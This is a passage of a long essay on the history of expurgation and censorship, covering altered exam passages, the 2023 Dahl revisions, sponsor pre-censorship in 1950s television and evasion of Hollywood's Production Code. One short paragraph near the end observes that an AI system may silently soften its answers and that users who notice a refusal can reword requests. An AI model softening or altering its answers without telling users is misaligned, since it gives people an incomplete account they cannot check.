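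Roseanne DeFabio, an assistant commissioner at the department, said the changes followed its sensitivity guidelines, which were meant to keep students from feeling "uncomfortable in a testing situation". That concern is reasonable, because students can't stop reading a compulsory exam, and a distressing passage could lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how well they read. But the exam didn't need that particular page of Singer, so the department could have chosen a different passage. Removing Jews from a Singer story was also a strange way to show consideration for Jewish students.

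DeFabio thought marking altered passages was worth considering but saw no need to ask authors for permission. The authors Heifetz reached were angry, whether or not they had a legal claim. Dillard wrote that the edited passage was "neither mine nor true to my lived experience".

The state changed its policy within days. Brookings' *Educational Insensitivity* (2002) reported that Richard Mills, the education commissioner, had ordered examiners to leave literary passages unchanged except for length. This exception still let examiners choose which lines to cut. Schwartz, writing for booksellers, reported complaints about altered works on the June and August exams of the same year. The June exams may have been ready before the order, but the state also defended one omission by saying the missing final paragraphs were only a summary. Ravitch (2012), in *NY State Education Department Is a Problem*,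 recalled that the next Regents exam printed only one of the four stanzas of Matthew Arnold's "Dover Beach".

Historian of education Diane Ravitch traced similar guidelines through American textbook and test publishing in her book *The Language Police* (2003). The New York promise did not last. In 2012, the state again promised to keep edited passages out of its tests, as Chalkbeat's *States promise to bar edited test passages repeats 2002 vow* (2012) reported.

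### Roald Dahl's books in 2023

In February 2023 the British press reported that the publisher Puffin and the company that manages Roald Dahl's rights had made hundreds of changes to his children's books. Dahl had died in 1990. Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, became "enormous" instead of "fat". In *The Witches*, Dahl explains that witches wear wigs to hide their bald heads, and the editors added a sentence saying that women may wear wigs for other reasons. City Journal's *Bowdlers Return* placed the revisions in the Bowdlers' tradition, although the Bowdlers had promised not to add anything.

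Puffin had partly disclosed the revisions by telling readers on the copyright page that it regularly reviewed the language of the books. Like Thomas Bowdler's disclosure, this was a general statement with no list of changes. But Bowdler put his on the title page, where a buyer would see it, while few parents study a copyright page before reading to a child.

After a week of protest, the publisher announced that it would keep the older texts in print as a separate collection, so people buying paper copies could choose between the versions. For some e-book owners, the new wording automatically replaced the wording they had bought, without giving them a choice.

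The automatic updates also removed a safeguard that had worked in the earlier cases. Bradbury's students and Heifetz both discovered the changes because they had an older copy to compare. A publisher that can update a book on the reader's device can replace the older copy, so a reader who remembers a different word may have no way to check.

### The argument from access

Expurgators can reply that many of their readers would otherwise have had nothing. Francis Jeffrey defended the Bowdlers this way in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1821. As First Things' *Bowdlerized Shakespeare* quotes him, a father could not read some passages aloud to his children, and almost everybody had felt the "extreme awkwardness, and even distress" of stumbling on one. Families often read books aloud for enjoyment, so one unsuitable line could keep them from reading a play at all.

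The Bowdlers were not the strictest people of their time. The *Christian Observer*'s reviewer of the 1807 edition thought nobody should read Shakespeare at all. Hunter (1969), in *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy*, a review of Perrin's book, quotes the American poet Sidney Lanier wishing he could "blot" the classic English novels from the earth. Hunter calls expurgation the best compromise available with such opinions. Perrin thought Henrietta's method laughable but her aim honourable. Longman, the London publisher, eventually printed 15,250 sets of *The Family Shakespeare*. In 1894 the poet Swinburne, who was no prude, said that no man had done Shakespeare better service than Bowdler, because he had made it possible to give the plays to children.

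The more an editor cuts from a play, the less readers gain from having access to it. Rosa Baughan thought the Bowdler edition too timid, and in the 1860s she published her own edition for girls, in which *Hamlet* takes up 15 pages and *Romeo and Juliet* nine. Yarn notes that Baughan admitted losing most of the comedy and believed girls were the readers least likely to appreciate it.

Parents buy children's books by recent authors to entertain a particular child rather than to study the past, and many already change a word or two while reading aloud. If a book contains an insult that parents no longer want to say, they may stop buying it, leaving it only in libraries. Authors sometimes accept the need for changes themselves. The Oompa-Loompas of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* were African pygmies in 1964, and Dahl rewrote them in the early 1970s after criticism. That precedent gives the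 2023 edits only a little support, since Dahl chose his own replacement and the editors had to guess what he would have wanted.

One harm of altering a book is that readers can form false beliefs about what its author wrote, or about what people of the time found acceptable. Barrett gives an example of an expert being misled. The critic F. R. Leavis praised Henry James's first published novel for showing early signs of the mature master, but he was quoting from a text that James had rewritten more than thirty years later. James made those changes himself, and anyone could have looked up the earlier edition, whereas a reader of the 1976 *Fahrenheit 451* had no reason to look.

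Altered texts also attribute words to people who did not write them. Chris Finan, who led a booksellers' free-expression group, told Schwartz that he didn't want students to think "great writers were such bores". Several modern writers have mistakenly mocked Bowdler himself for changing Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!", a change two American editors made in 1865.

Announcing the cuts answers much of the complaint about attribution, because a buyer of *The Family Shakespeare* knew that it was not all of Shakespeare. It does less to protect the record, which depends on somebody continuing to print the full text. Jeffrey had begun by asking for a version that families could read, but in the same review, according to Trettien's notes, he declared every other edition obsolete and argued that what "ought not to have been written, should cease to be printed". In 1976, Ballantine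 unintentionally let an expurgated edition become the only one.

Perrin distinguished bowdlerism from censorship because governments usually impose censorship, while bowdlerism is "a voluntary act". It was voluntary for Ballantine's editors and the New York examiners, but not for Bradbury or a student taking the Regents exam.

The access argument also assumes that the reader's family or school would reject the uncut book, which expurgators rarely test. Sometimes the assumption is probably right. In 2006, according to *Reason*, parents in a Texas school district objected to the language in the restored *Fahrenheit 451*, including one father who admitted that he hadn't read it, but the school board voted to keep teaching the book.

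## Changes made in advance for broadcasters and sponsors

Ballantine's editors guessed at what schools might object to in *Fahrenheit 451*, but they started from a printed book, so readers could eventually compare the two versions. Television writers in the 1950s often made similar guesses before they had written anything. Rod Serling, who had won three Emmys for his television plays, said of this habit, "We practice it all the time," in a September 1959 interview published as *Mike Wallace tunes up for 60 Minutes in this 1959 interview*. Writers knew which subjects would cause trouble with a sponsor or its advertising agency and avoided them.

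This anticipatory self-censorship, which Serling and Wallace called "pre-censorship", leaves historians less evidence than obeying an instruction does. Instructions usually come in letters, such as those Breen wrote about *Double Indemnity*, or at meetings, and there is normally an earlier draft to compare. A writer who foresees the objection needs no instruction and may never write the draft, as with the plays that Serling's colleagues decided not to write.

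Most of the evidence therefore comes from people describing how they worked. In 1959 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, authorised a study of how the networks obtained their programmes. In *The Sponsor*, the broadcasting historian Erik Barnouw quotes the testimony of C. Terence Clyne, a vice president of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, which spent about $100 million a year on television and radio for its clients. Clyne said the agency had seldom needed to veto anything, because producers and writers were "normally pretty well aware of what might not be acceptable". When asked, he agreed that they knew the limits before they started writing. Several executives offered this as reassurance, but Barnouw thought "the tamed artist" might be as ominous as a sponsor with a veto.

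### Who had to approve a programme

NBC had a written code by 1934. *They Keep the Standards High*, an article in Radio Age, the magazine of NBC's parent company, described the department that applied the code. The "continuity acceptance" staff, 14 of them in New York, reviewed every script and film, including the commercials. By 1957 the department had 35 people across the country, who also checked old Hollywood films, popular songs and Shakespeare (Gross, 1957). Two years later the public learned that quiz show producers had been giving contestants the answers. NBC responded by enlarging the department's duties and renaming it "standards and practices".

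The networks' review departments kept growing. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices* reports that by 1985 each traditional network employed at least 80 reviewers. They read every episode's script and reviewed the episode again during recording. News programmes were exempt. A network could also cut a finished programme, as ABC did to Monty Python in 1975, which led to the lawsuit *Gilliam v. ABC*.

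Sponsors often got involved before the network did. Until about 1960 a single company might pay for a whole series. A speaker in a meeting transcript held by UNLV Special Collections described the customary "burden" on producers, who submitted a synopsis, then a script before filming, and finally a rough cut. Broadcasting Telecasting (1961) reported that one sponsor, Armstrong, met at least monthly to discuss programme ideas, then reviewed each first draft with its agency and the producer. Armstrong's officials asked, among other things, whether a script was in good taste and contributed to "the public good". The producer had usually already noticed the problems they raised, and the company had cancelled eight scripts in five years.

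Some sponsors' rules were much more specific. An agency executive told the FCC about two cigarette companies that sponsored similar programmes. The maker of filter cigarettes wanted villains to smoke unfiltered ones, and the maker of unfiltered cigarettes wanted them to smoke filter cigarettes.

The networks also depended on affiliates, independently owned stations that could decline to carry a programme. Affiliates held their own licences and were legally responsible for what they broadcast. The standards departments acted on the affiliates' behalf, so a reviewer in New York had to consider how a play might be received in Mississippi.

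After the quiz scandals, the networks took more control from the sponsors. In May 1960 a trade magazine predicted that the networks would hold the licences to four out of five of the next season's prime-time shows, which reversed the earlier arrangement. CBS president Frank Stanton still assured advertisers that nobody should force them into programmes "incompatible with their objectives".

From 1952, the industry's Television Code added another set of rules, covering responsibilities to children and the community, general programme standards, and advertising time. Its advertising limits were exact, allowing ten minutes of non-programme material in a prime-time hour as of 1970. The programme standards needed much more interpretation. A 1975 rule, for example, kept entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" out of the early evening.

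Writers and producers sued over that rule. Judge Ferguson (1976), in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, found that the FCC had pressured the networks and the broadcasters' association into adopting it, although the FCC denied having acted at all. He thought any station could choose to follow the rule, but objected to the association's review board acting as "a national board of censors". The association suspended its programme standards that year. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979, holding that the FCC should have considered the dispute first. The Code's advertising limits ended when an antitrust suit was settled in 1982, and after that the networks relied on their own written standards.

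### Serling's two plays about Emmett Till

In August 1955 two white men in Mississippi kidnapped and murdered Emmett Till, a black 14-year-old from Chicago who had reportedly whistled at a white woman. An all-white jury acquitted them after deliberating for 67 minutes. Serling wanted to write about a town that protects its own killers from outside criticism. He sold the idea to *The United States Steel Hour*, a drama series that the Theatre Guild produced for the steel company.

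The largest change probably came before there was a script to censor. Albarella's *Noon on Doomsday* quotes a 1957 account in which Serling insisted that the story had never involved "a black-white issue" and that the victim was an old Jewish pawnbroker from the start. Barnouw says Serling agreed to remove the racial element while discussing the idea with the Theatre Guild, because he wanted to make the sale. In 1959 Serling told Wallace that he had first written the script "using black and white". The 1957 account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed, and the remark to Wallace leaves out the pawnbroker. But nobody seems to have produced a document that settles whether Serling changed the victim's race on his own or because the Guild asked.

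The Guild, the agency and the sponsor all accepted the play with the pawnbroker, and rehearsals began. Then a reporter suggested to Serling that it sounded like the Till case. He replied, "If the shoe fits", and newspapers announced a play about Till. Executives told him that the White Citizens' Councils, which were campaigning to preserve segregation in the South, were threatening to boycott U.S. Steel. About thirty people went over the script, and Serling attended at least two meetings a day for more than a week. The changes came roughly in this order:

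1. The pawnbroker became an unnamed foreigner. The agency had wanted no suggestion of a minority at all, so even this was a concession to Serling.
2. Somebody proposed making the killer a decent American boy who had briefly gone wrong. Serling fought this, and the killer in the broadcast is still a drunken bully.
3. The reviewers changed any dialogue that might sound Southern, banned the word "lynch", and removed customs and even food that might suggest the South.
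4. The town, which Serling had left unidentified, moved to New England. To establish this, the play had to open on a white church spire.
5. Coca-Cola bottles came off the set because the sponsor thought they looked Southern.
6. A notice on the screen stated that the play had "no connection" with any real people, places or events.

*Noon on Doomsday* aired on 25 April 1956. It kept the quick acquittal of a guilty man and the town's hostility to a reporter from New York. In one scene the defence lawyer's father accuses the town of caring more about who the victim was than about the crime. The play was still recognisably about prejudice, but it contained nothing about black Americans or the South. Serling thought his characters were left shouting about "something that had become too vague to warrant any shouting". Albarella, who has seen the broadcast, considers it mediocre but better than Serling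 suggested.

The notice was worse than silence because it was untrue. The script's history also suggests that the sponsor worried more about publicity than content, since everyone had approved the pawnbroker until the newspapers mentioned Till.

Serling tried again with *A Town Has Turned to Dust*, which he planned as a contemporary drama for the CBS series *Playhouse 90*. According to *50 Years Later, Rod Serling's Play Is Performed* (Miller, 2008), five of the series' six sponsors refused the outline. The black victim became Mexican, and the story moved back to 1890. In the version broadcast on 19 June 1958, a bigoted storekeeper stirs up a small town to racial violence, and the weak sheriff must face the consequences. Mark Quigley, a television curator at UCLA, calls it a bold statement against prejudice despite the sponsors' censorship.

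The second play kept more of the subject, since it was openly about racial hatred. But it moved the story almost seventy years into the past, so viewers could condemn the hatred without thinking about a Mississippi jury in 1955.

### Gas in *Judgment at Nuremberg*

In April 1959 *Playhouse 90* broadcast *Judgment at Nuremberg*, a play about the trial of Nazi judges. The American Gas Association was one of the sponsors. Near the end, an American judge, played by Claude Rains, asks how anyone could expect him to understand the extermination of men, women and children in gas ovens. In *The Glory and the Dream*, Manchester (1973) describes Rains's lips moving silently at the words "gas ovens".

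Manchester says the association insisted on the cut. But Nicholas Keesely, an executive at the association's advertising agency, told the FCC that the objection came from the agency. "This is our job," he said. His staff had noticed about half a dozen references to gas in the script and raised them with CBS, which agreed to remove the word. CBS took out some of the references but missed others, so an engineer deleted the word during the broadcast.

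Keesely's account is probably better evidence because he took part, but he also had a reason to claim credit. Agencies earned commissions for looking after clients' interests, and Barnouw thinks this led some witnesses to exaggerate their role. If Keesely was right, the sponsor may never have had to ask for the change.

The deletion became notorious because viewers could hear it. TIME called it some of the most naive censorship ever inflicted on a show. Serling complained to Wallace that the camps had used cyanide, which had nothing to do with the gas in a kitchen stove. But CBS had also cut references from the script beforehand for the same purpose, and viewers had no way to notice those cuts.

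### The Smothers Brothers

Tom and Dick Smothers cared much less about avoiding objections. Their variety show, *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour*, began on CBS in 1967. That April, Tom and the comedian Elaine May played censors removing words such as "breast" from an imaginary script, and CBS cut the sketch. On a later show, according to Television Academy's *Dick Smothers and Tom Smothers*, Tom held up the censored script and joked about it. In September, CBS disallowed Pete Seeger's performance of "Waist Deep in the Big Muddy", an antiwar song that the network's reviewers considered demeaning to the troops. Seeger returned a few months later and sang it on the air.

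By 1969 the Smothers brothers and CBS were arguing about who set the rules. TIME's *People* (1969) quotes Tom Smothers saying that the brothers wanted to "push for new standards of broadcast content". Robert Wood, the president of CBS Television, wired back that they were not free to use the show for that purpose. CBS then dropped the show, saying that the brothers had missed a Wednesday deadline for delivering a tape and that the tape contained a mock sermon in poor taste. Tom replied that the contract had no such deadline and that CBS's Los Angeles office had received the tape that Wednesday anyway. According to TIME's *Censorship*, almost nobody believed the network.

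CBS also held that free speech was a matter for news programmes and that entertainment should not present political views, as *Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour* (Aichinger, 2009) explains. The brothers sued for breach of contract and won, but CBS had already taken them off the air. Because they fought in public, the dispute left a record in telegrams, press reports and a court case, and viewers learned about some of the cuts. The dispute also showed other performers what they might lose by fighting.

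### Who gets the blame

Viewers can't complain about a scene they never knew existed, so gatekeepers take the blame for what airs but seldom for what they cut. If a reviewer thinks a scene has a one in twenty chance of causing a scandal, passing it puts the reviewer's job at some risk, while cutting it has almost no consequences for the reviewer, even if it was the best scene in the play. A vague rule such as "good taste" makes cutting easier because the reviewer can stretch it to cover almost any doubtful case.

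The penalties for broadcasting controversial material could be severe. In a Television Academy Foundation interview, former ABC executive Alfred Schneider says that one controversial episode of the drama series *Bus Stop* led to the downfall of the network's president, Oliver Treyz, and to further inquiries into television violence. A network president would probably not have lost his job because a reviewer had made a good play duller.

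A few determined people could also look like a large part of the audience. Serling repeated a story about an episode of *Lassie* in which the dog had puppies. Some of the angry cards had the same handwriting and identical postmarks, but each was counted as a separate complaint. The producers were then told not to show the birth of puppies again. Serling had the story second-hand, but Barnouw documents a more serious case. In the early 1950s Laurence Johnson, a supermarket executive, threatened to put signs beside a company's toothpaste saying that it employed "communist fronters" on its television series. The company immediately began checking its casts against blacklists. Products sold in supermarkets brought in more than 60 per cent of broadcasting revenue, so other sponsors were vulnerable to the same threat.

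Caution also accumulates when several people guess in turn. The writer avoids what the agency might reject, the agency avoids what its client might dislike, and the client worries about its customers. Each may add a safety margin without knowing that the others have too.

A sponsor could accept public criticism instead of interfering with a programme. The aluminium company Alcoa promised the journalist Edward R. Murrow that it would not interfere with his series *See It Now*, and it kept that promise when his programmes on Senator Joseph McCarthy drew mail that was five to four against Murrow. Alcoa wanted to be associated with Murrow's good name because it had recently lost an antitrust case. It stopped sponsoring the series a year later, saying it needed to concentrate on sales promotion. Barnouw thinks Alcoa's experience made most other sponsors wary of documentaries.

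### The case for the departments

Broadcasters used a limited number of public frequencies, and the departments argued that this gave them duties to the whole audience. Programmes also came into homes where children might be watching and parents had no chance to check them first. In the early 1950s many cities had only one station, so a family that disliked a programme could not change channels. Subscription television later gave this argument some support. HBO could show sex and violence that the broadcast networks would not, partly because its viewers had chosen to pay for the channel. But the shortage of channels also hurt anyone who wanted to see Serling's original play, because they could not turn to another version as readers who disliked Bowdler's Shakespeare could.

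Stockton Helffrich, who ran NBC's department, said its job was to help producers say what they wanted in an acceptable way, rather than to tell them what they couldn't do. He handled Elvis Presley this way. After Presley's appearance on Milton Berle's show brought a flood of complaints from parents, Steve Allen asked to book him on another NBC programme. Helffrich agreed, provided the cameras showed less of Presley's hips. The booking went ahead, and fans saw most of the performance.

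The Museum of Broadcast Communications argues more broadly that avoiding offence may have made television bland but also made possible a national system paid for by advertising. Individual programmes sometimes needed the same compromise. Five of six sponsors opposed the outline of *A Town Has Turned to Dust*, so it probably would not have aired unchanged. The argument is weaker for *Noon on Doomsday*, which everyone had approved before the newspaper stories. The boycott threat may have made some further change necessary, but it is hard to believe that the play could not have aired without removing the Coca-Cola bottles.

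Serling had gone along with those changes because he thought it was better to "say something than nothing". By 1959 he was tired of compromising. He told Wallace that he no longer wanted to fight sponsors, and that his new series, *The Twilight Zone*, would not deal with current social problems. When Wallace asked whether this was pre-censorship, Serling said no, because a half-hour fantasy show was not meant for social criticism. His sponsors had changed only one line in the first 18 scripts. A sailor on a British ship was supposed to ask for a pot of tea, but one of the sponsors sold instant coffee, so the line was changed to have him ask for a tray.

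## How writers and directors evaded the editing

Serling gave up fighting his sponsors after losing most of the fights. Hollywood's comedy directors worked under stricter written rules but got more of what they wanted onto the screen through evasion, which means keeping a forbidden meaning in a form the gatekeeper will pass. Evasion can work even when the gatekeeper understands the meaning. Joseph Breen's staff at the PCA often knew exactly what a scene implied and gave the film its seal anyway.

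The Code's text, reprinted in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, bans obscenity by suggestion, "even when likely to be understood only by part of the audience". But in 1931 Jason Joy, then administering the Code, suggested that films find ways of hinting that a sophisticated viewer would understand and an inexperienced one would miss (quoted in Glitre 2025, *Sacred Intimacies*), and the office mostly followed his advice.

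### Four forms of evasion

A double meaning gives one line both an innocent sense and a forbidden one. In *My Favorite Wife* (1940), Nick has his shipwrecked wife, Ellen, declared dead and remarries, and Ellen returns the same day. She follows the newlyweds to their hotel and tells the clerk that she is "not exactly" Nick's wife. This is true, since she is legally dead, but the clerk takes her for a mistress, and the audience can laugh at his mistake. Breen had rejected the script in November 1939 for its "general offensive sex suggestiveness" and listed five problems, including the hotel scenes. He then met the director and sent six pages of comments. Glitre compared the scripts with the film and found that only one of the five, a scene of the children walking into their mother's bedroom, had been removed completely.

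Film-makers could also cut away and let the audience imagine the rest. *The Awful Truth* (1937) ends with a couple in adjoining bedrooms, minutes before their divorce takes effect at midnight. As midnight strikes, the film cuts to a cuckoo clock, where a male figure turns and follows the female one through her door. Doherty (2007), in *Hollywood's Censor*, quotes Breen's warning that the scripted ending seemed "possibly dangerous". After seeing the film, one of his staff assured him that the scene was charming and in good taste. The wife is lying in a double bed. Maltby traces the rule that married couples must sleep in twin beds to the British censors, although many people believe it came from the Code.

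Some writers included material as a decoy, to trade away for what they wanted to keep. The screenwriter Donald Ogden Stewart recalled that he always wrote three or four such scenes for Breen to throw out. In *How he (mostly) got away with it*, Bernstein (2015) thinks Preston Sturges did the same in *The Lady Eve* (1941), a comedy about a cardsharp, Jean, and a naive rich man, Charles. In the first script, they embraced on a couch on her private deck, and then a lighted cigarette flew over the rail into the sea. Breen ordered the scene out because it showed "a sex affair" without compensating moral values. Sturges moved the embrace to the ship's bow and faded out on it. Breen then let him keep several other lines, including Jean's "Don't you think we ought to go to bed?", on the understanding that Barbara Stanwyck would say it without innuendo. The letters document this exchange but don't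 show that Sturges planned it, since they would look the same if he had simply gone too far in the first script.

The boldest method was to obey a rule while mocking it. The Code protected the sanctity of marriage, so in *The Miracle of Morgan's Creek* (1944) Sturges gave his pregnant heroine, Trudy, a husband. She married him under a false name after a party for departing soldiers and can't remember who he is. Breen's office, the military and the Legion of Decency all examined the film closely before it got a seal, and afterwards only one state board cut a line. Trudy gives birth to six babies, and a viewer in Minneapolis complained that "my boy" thought she must have spent the night with six soldiers or sailors, the kind of inference Joy had assumed the inexperienced would miss.

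### *Casablanca*

In *Casablanca* (1942), Rick is an American who runs a nightclub in Morocco. Ilsa, with whom he had an affair in Paris, arrives with her husband, the Resistance leader Victor Laszlo. The couple need the letters of transit that Rick is hiding.

The Los Angeles Times, drawing on a published collection of the office's letters, describes several objections to *Casablanca*. Breen objected to the suggestion that Ilsa had been married throughout the affair. In the film she was married, but she believed her husband was dead. Rick could not say "What the hell is that you're playing?" to his pianist, so he says "What's that you're playing?" The office also would not let the police chief, Captain Renault, trade exit visas for sex.

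This trade did not entirely disappear from the film. A young Bulgarian refugee asks Rick about a woman who does something to save her husband and keeps it secret from him. *You must remember this, even though I sort of didn't*, on David Bordwell's website on cinema, notes that Rick answers with a stricken eleven-second stare. Some viewers clearly understood, because a wartime government report on the film, reproduced by Digital History, lists "women sell themselves" among the refugees' miseries.

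The office was less flexible about killing. Rick originally shot the Nazi officer, Major Strasser, in cold blood. The producer, Hal Wallis, recalled filming this without Breen's approval and having to reshoot all of it so that Strasser raises his gun first. Doherty, in *Here's Looking at You, Casablanca*, calls this the only serious dispute with the office during production. The original play and the earliest scripts already kept Ilsa with her husband, and Doherty rejects the legend that nobody knew until the last day of shooting which man she would choose.

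The film's best-known piece of evasion lasts three and a half seconds. Ilsa comes to Rick's room at night, threatens him with a gun, then breaks down and says she still loves him. They embrace in close-up. The picture dissolves to the airport tower with its searchlight turning, then back to Rick at his window, smoking. "And then?" he asks, and she goes on with her story. Žižek, in *Shostakovich in Casablanca*, sets out the clues that Maltby found in a 1996 essay on the scene:

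| They slept together | They only talked |
|---|---|
| A dissolve from a passionate embrace usually meant sex | The tower shot can stand for the few seconds it lasts |
| Rick is smoking, as film lovers did afterwards | The conversation seems to continue without a break |
| The tower is a crude phallic joke | The bed in the background is undisturbed |

Maltby argues that the scene tells two clear stories that can't both be true, so two people in neighbouring seats could each enjoy a different one. Later dialogue fits both stories. Rick tells Laszlo that Ilsa pretended to love him still, "and I let her pretend", which could describe a conversation or a night together. Žižek adds that a single viewer can hold both readings, because the innocent story makes it permissible to imagine the other one.

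Howard Koch, one of the screenwriters, planned a sequel about the son Rick and Ilsa conceived that night, according to Cinephilia & Beyond's *The immortal 'Casablanca'*. But he wrote it years later, when he needed a plot for a new film, so it is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 1942.

### A joint product of studio and censor

Maltby argues that studios and censors produced the ambiguity in these scenes together, for commercial reasons, and that the scenes were not victories over Breen. The industry had decided against a ratings system, so it had to sell the same film to children, churchgoers and city audiences who wanted something racier. The Code limited how explicit a film could be, and within that limit studios and censors worked out conventions that let experienced viewers see more than others did.

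Ruth Vasey's point that a producer could deny any improper meaning also applied to the office. If somebody complained about a dissolve, the office could reply that nothing on the screen broke the Code.

There is good evidence that Breen's office helped filmmakers get material past the Code. Breen told Sturges's studio that the embrace in *The Lady Eve* would be better with the couple standing up. In an anecdote that Maltby reports, the director Josef von Sternberg described a point in his story as "a brief romantic interlude". Breen demanded, in much coarser language, that he admit the characters had sex, and then advised him how to get it past the Code. The dialogue is too neat to trust word for word, but Breen's behaviour in it matches the letters.

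Breen and the filmmakers usually created the ambiguity together, but sometimes a director got material past him against his wishes. He gave Ernst Lubitsch's *The Merry Widow* (1934) a seal, then wrote an apologetic memo to Will Hays calling parts of it bawdy. In a 1941 letter that Doherty quotes, he observed that "the boys hereabouts have come to know the Code pretty well". They were writing scenes he would have preferred not to pass but could find no grounds to reject.

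Deniability did little to satisfy the state censors, who had not taken part in the bargaining and judged only the finished film. *The Lady Eve* passed uncut in New York, but Kansas, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania demanded cuts, mostly to material Breen had not mentioned. An inspector in San Antonio removed two long scenes in Jean's cabin and told Breen which section of the Code they violated.

### Hitchcock's bargains

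Alfred Hitchcock at first complied with the Code rather than evading it. In the novel *Rebecca*, Maxim de Winter murders his first wife and escapes punishment, which the Code did not allow. John Billheimer, who wrote a book on Hitchcock and the censors, describes the solution in *Alfred Hitchcock and Hollywood's Production Code*, a podcast from the American free-speech organisation FIRE. Hitchcock suggested that Rebecca die by accident and that Maxim then behave just as if he had killed her. This removed the murder from the story, and David O. Selznick, who had paid $50,000 for a story about a man who kills his wife, was furious.

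As Hitchcock became more successful, he turned to decoys. The office objected to several things in the script of *To Catch a Thief* (1955), including a joke about French policemen looking at naughty postcards. Hitchcock filmed the joke anyway, then offered to remove it if he could keep a love scene between Cary Grant and Grace Kelly. The office wanted more, so he cut part of Kelly's dialogue. When that wasn't enough, he replaced the saxophone on the soundtrack with strings and argued that the scene was now romantic. Shurlock, newly in charge of the office, accepted this as long as the couple didn't end up lying down.

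Billheimer's story about *Psycho* (1960) is harder to believe. Three of five censors supposedly saw nudity in the shower scene. Hitchcock sent the scene back unchanged, and this time only the other two saw nudity. The story is suspiciously neat, and Billheimer mentions no letter or memo that records it.

### Whether the Code improved the films

Some critics think film-makers did better work because they had to be indirect. Bernstein quotes Elliot Rubinstein's verdict on the fast, eccentric romantic comedies of the period: "Screwball comedy is censored comedy." Most critics also prefer *His Girl Friday* to the earlier, less restricted film of the same play.

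The surviving drafts of *The Lady Eve* provide more specific evidence. In the first script, Charles sleeps with Jean after seeing proof that she is a cardsharp, which makes him a cad. When Sturges reworked the scene that Breen had rejected, he also moved the discovery to the following morning, so Charles is merely a prig. Sturges improved the plot while responding to Breen's objection, but he might have fixed it anyway.

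Some producers were grateful as well. Arthur Hornblow, who made *Gaslight* (1944), said he found satisfaction in getting a point across "in the right way, instead of the easy way". *Kings Row* (1942) was adapted from a novel full of incest and disease, and Wallis decided that Breen's changes were for the best because too much grimness might have hurt the film at the box office. Bowman, in *Breaking the Code*, thinks the film also benefited artistically, because replacing the incest with hereditary insanity made it more balanced.

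This argument is flawed because people remember the successes. The association counted more than 6,000 features that passed through its system in just under fifteen years, but admirers of the Code tend to cite the same few dozen. Those films also had unusually talented directors. Lubitsch's admirers said he could suggest more with a bride cracking a boiled egg than others could with a kiss, but he was already known for his distinctive style by 1926, four years before the Code.

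Nobody can compare the successes with the films that studios never made. Billheimer's example is *Personal History*, a journalist's memoir that warned about the rise of Nazism. Film-makers struggled to adapt it and gave up for fear of offending the German government. Hitchcock eventually turned it into *Foreign Correspondent* (1940), a spy thriller that kept almost nothing of the book. The Code probably pushed some gifted people towards better scenes, but that doesn't show that it improved American films.

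Evasion also left many viewers with only the censored version, because they missed the hints. In *The Maltese Falcon* (1941), Humphrey Bogart's detective calls a young gunman a "gunsel", which was slang for a homosexual. The office missed the meaning, but so did much of the audience, and the word has since come to mean a gunman. Local censors could remove even the hints. Those in Pennsylvania and Kansas cut most of the two cabin scenes in *The Lady Eve*.

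A hint works only if viewers can supply the missing part. Most adults could do that when the hint was about sex. But a viewer of *Noon on Doomsday* who had never heard of Emmett Till could not have worked out what had happened in Mississippi by seeing a New England church spire.

### Why evasion depends on knowing the rule

The political philosopher Leo Strauss offered a general theory of evasion in *Persecution and the Art of Writing*, published as an essay in 1941 and a book in 1952. He argued that persecution cannot stop independent thinkers from publishing forbidden views if they write between the lines. They state the accepted opinion on the surface and leave clues for careful readers, such as a blunder that such a good writer would never make by accident. Careless readers miss the clues, and a censor who notices one has to prove that the blunder was deliberate.

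Strauss's theory explains deniability well, but it assumes that the censor reads less carefully than the intended audience. In Hollywood, the censors were often the most careful readers. The theory can also lead people to find messages that nobody put there. Žižek raises this problem about Shostakovich, whose admirers hear hidden dissent in his triumphant Soviet symphonies. If thousands of concertgoers could hear it, he asks, why couldn't the official censors?

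This kind of writing works only if the author knows what the censor forbids and readers know that the author can't speak freely. Hollywood met both conditions. Breen told film-makers in his letters which lines might be cut, and Hitchcock used those objections to choose his decoys. Regular filmgoers knew that a film couldn't show sex, so they had learned what a dissolve might mean.

When a rule is vague, people may imagine a more specific one and evade that instead. Hitchcock believed that no kiss could last longer than three seconds, so in *Notorious* (1946) he had his stars repeatedly stop and resume kissing during a long embrace. The Los Angeles Times gives the limit as thirty seconds. The Code contains neither figure and bans only "excessive and lustful kissing". According to Billheimer, the censors denied ever timing kisses.

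Writers can't evade an edit they don't know about. Ballantine removed the swearing from the school edition of *Fahrenheit 451* without telling Ray Bradbury, so Bradbury had no chance to find a cleverer way to keep Montag's anger in it. Students thought they had the whole book, so they had no reason to look for implied meaning.

Users who know that an AI system has refused or changed something can reword the request or try a different system. They have less reason to do either if the system softens its answer without telling them. For the same reason, a company may want to keep some rules secret from people with dangerous aims.

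## Value judgements hidden in the cuts

In the mid-1930s the studio RKO was adapting *Winterset*, a play about a young man whose father was executed for a crime he did not commit. Breen thought the script had a "flavor suggestive of propaganda for radicalism". Maltby reports that he suggested diluting this by replacing "capitalist" with "lunatic" or some other word. Nothing in the Code banned the word "capitalist". Cinema-goers who heard "lunatic" would have had no reason to think anyone had objected to the film's politics.

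This would have been a hidden value choice. Americans disagreed in the 1930s about whether films should attack capitalists, and Breen's substitution would have settled the question for this film without telling the audience. A published rule is different because people can read it and object, as Selznick did over "damn". Some cuts hide little because almost nobody would dispute them, such as Breen's insistence in 1935 that kidnapping films not show how the kidnappers did it.

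These categories overlap. An official can use a published rule to make a judgement that the rule doesn't contain, and a cut that seems obviously right to everyone in the office may not seem so to people outside it.

### The cobbler's advice in *Baby Face*

In *Baby Face* (1933), Barbara Stanwyck plays Lily Powers, whose father runs an illegal bar and offers her to his customers. After he dies, she moves to New York and sleeps her way up the management of a bank. According to UCLA Film & Television Archive's *Baby Face*, Stanwyck and Darryl Zanuck, head of production at Warner Bros., developed the story as a female equivalent of the studio's gangster films.

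Before Lily leaves home, a cobbler named Kragg, who reads Nietzsche, tells her how to live. Senses of Cinema's *Baby Face* prints both versions of his speech, which compare as follows:

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Lily can get anything she wants because she has power over men | She can get anything she wants, "but there is a right way and a wrong way" |
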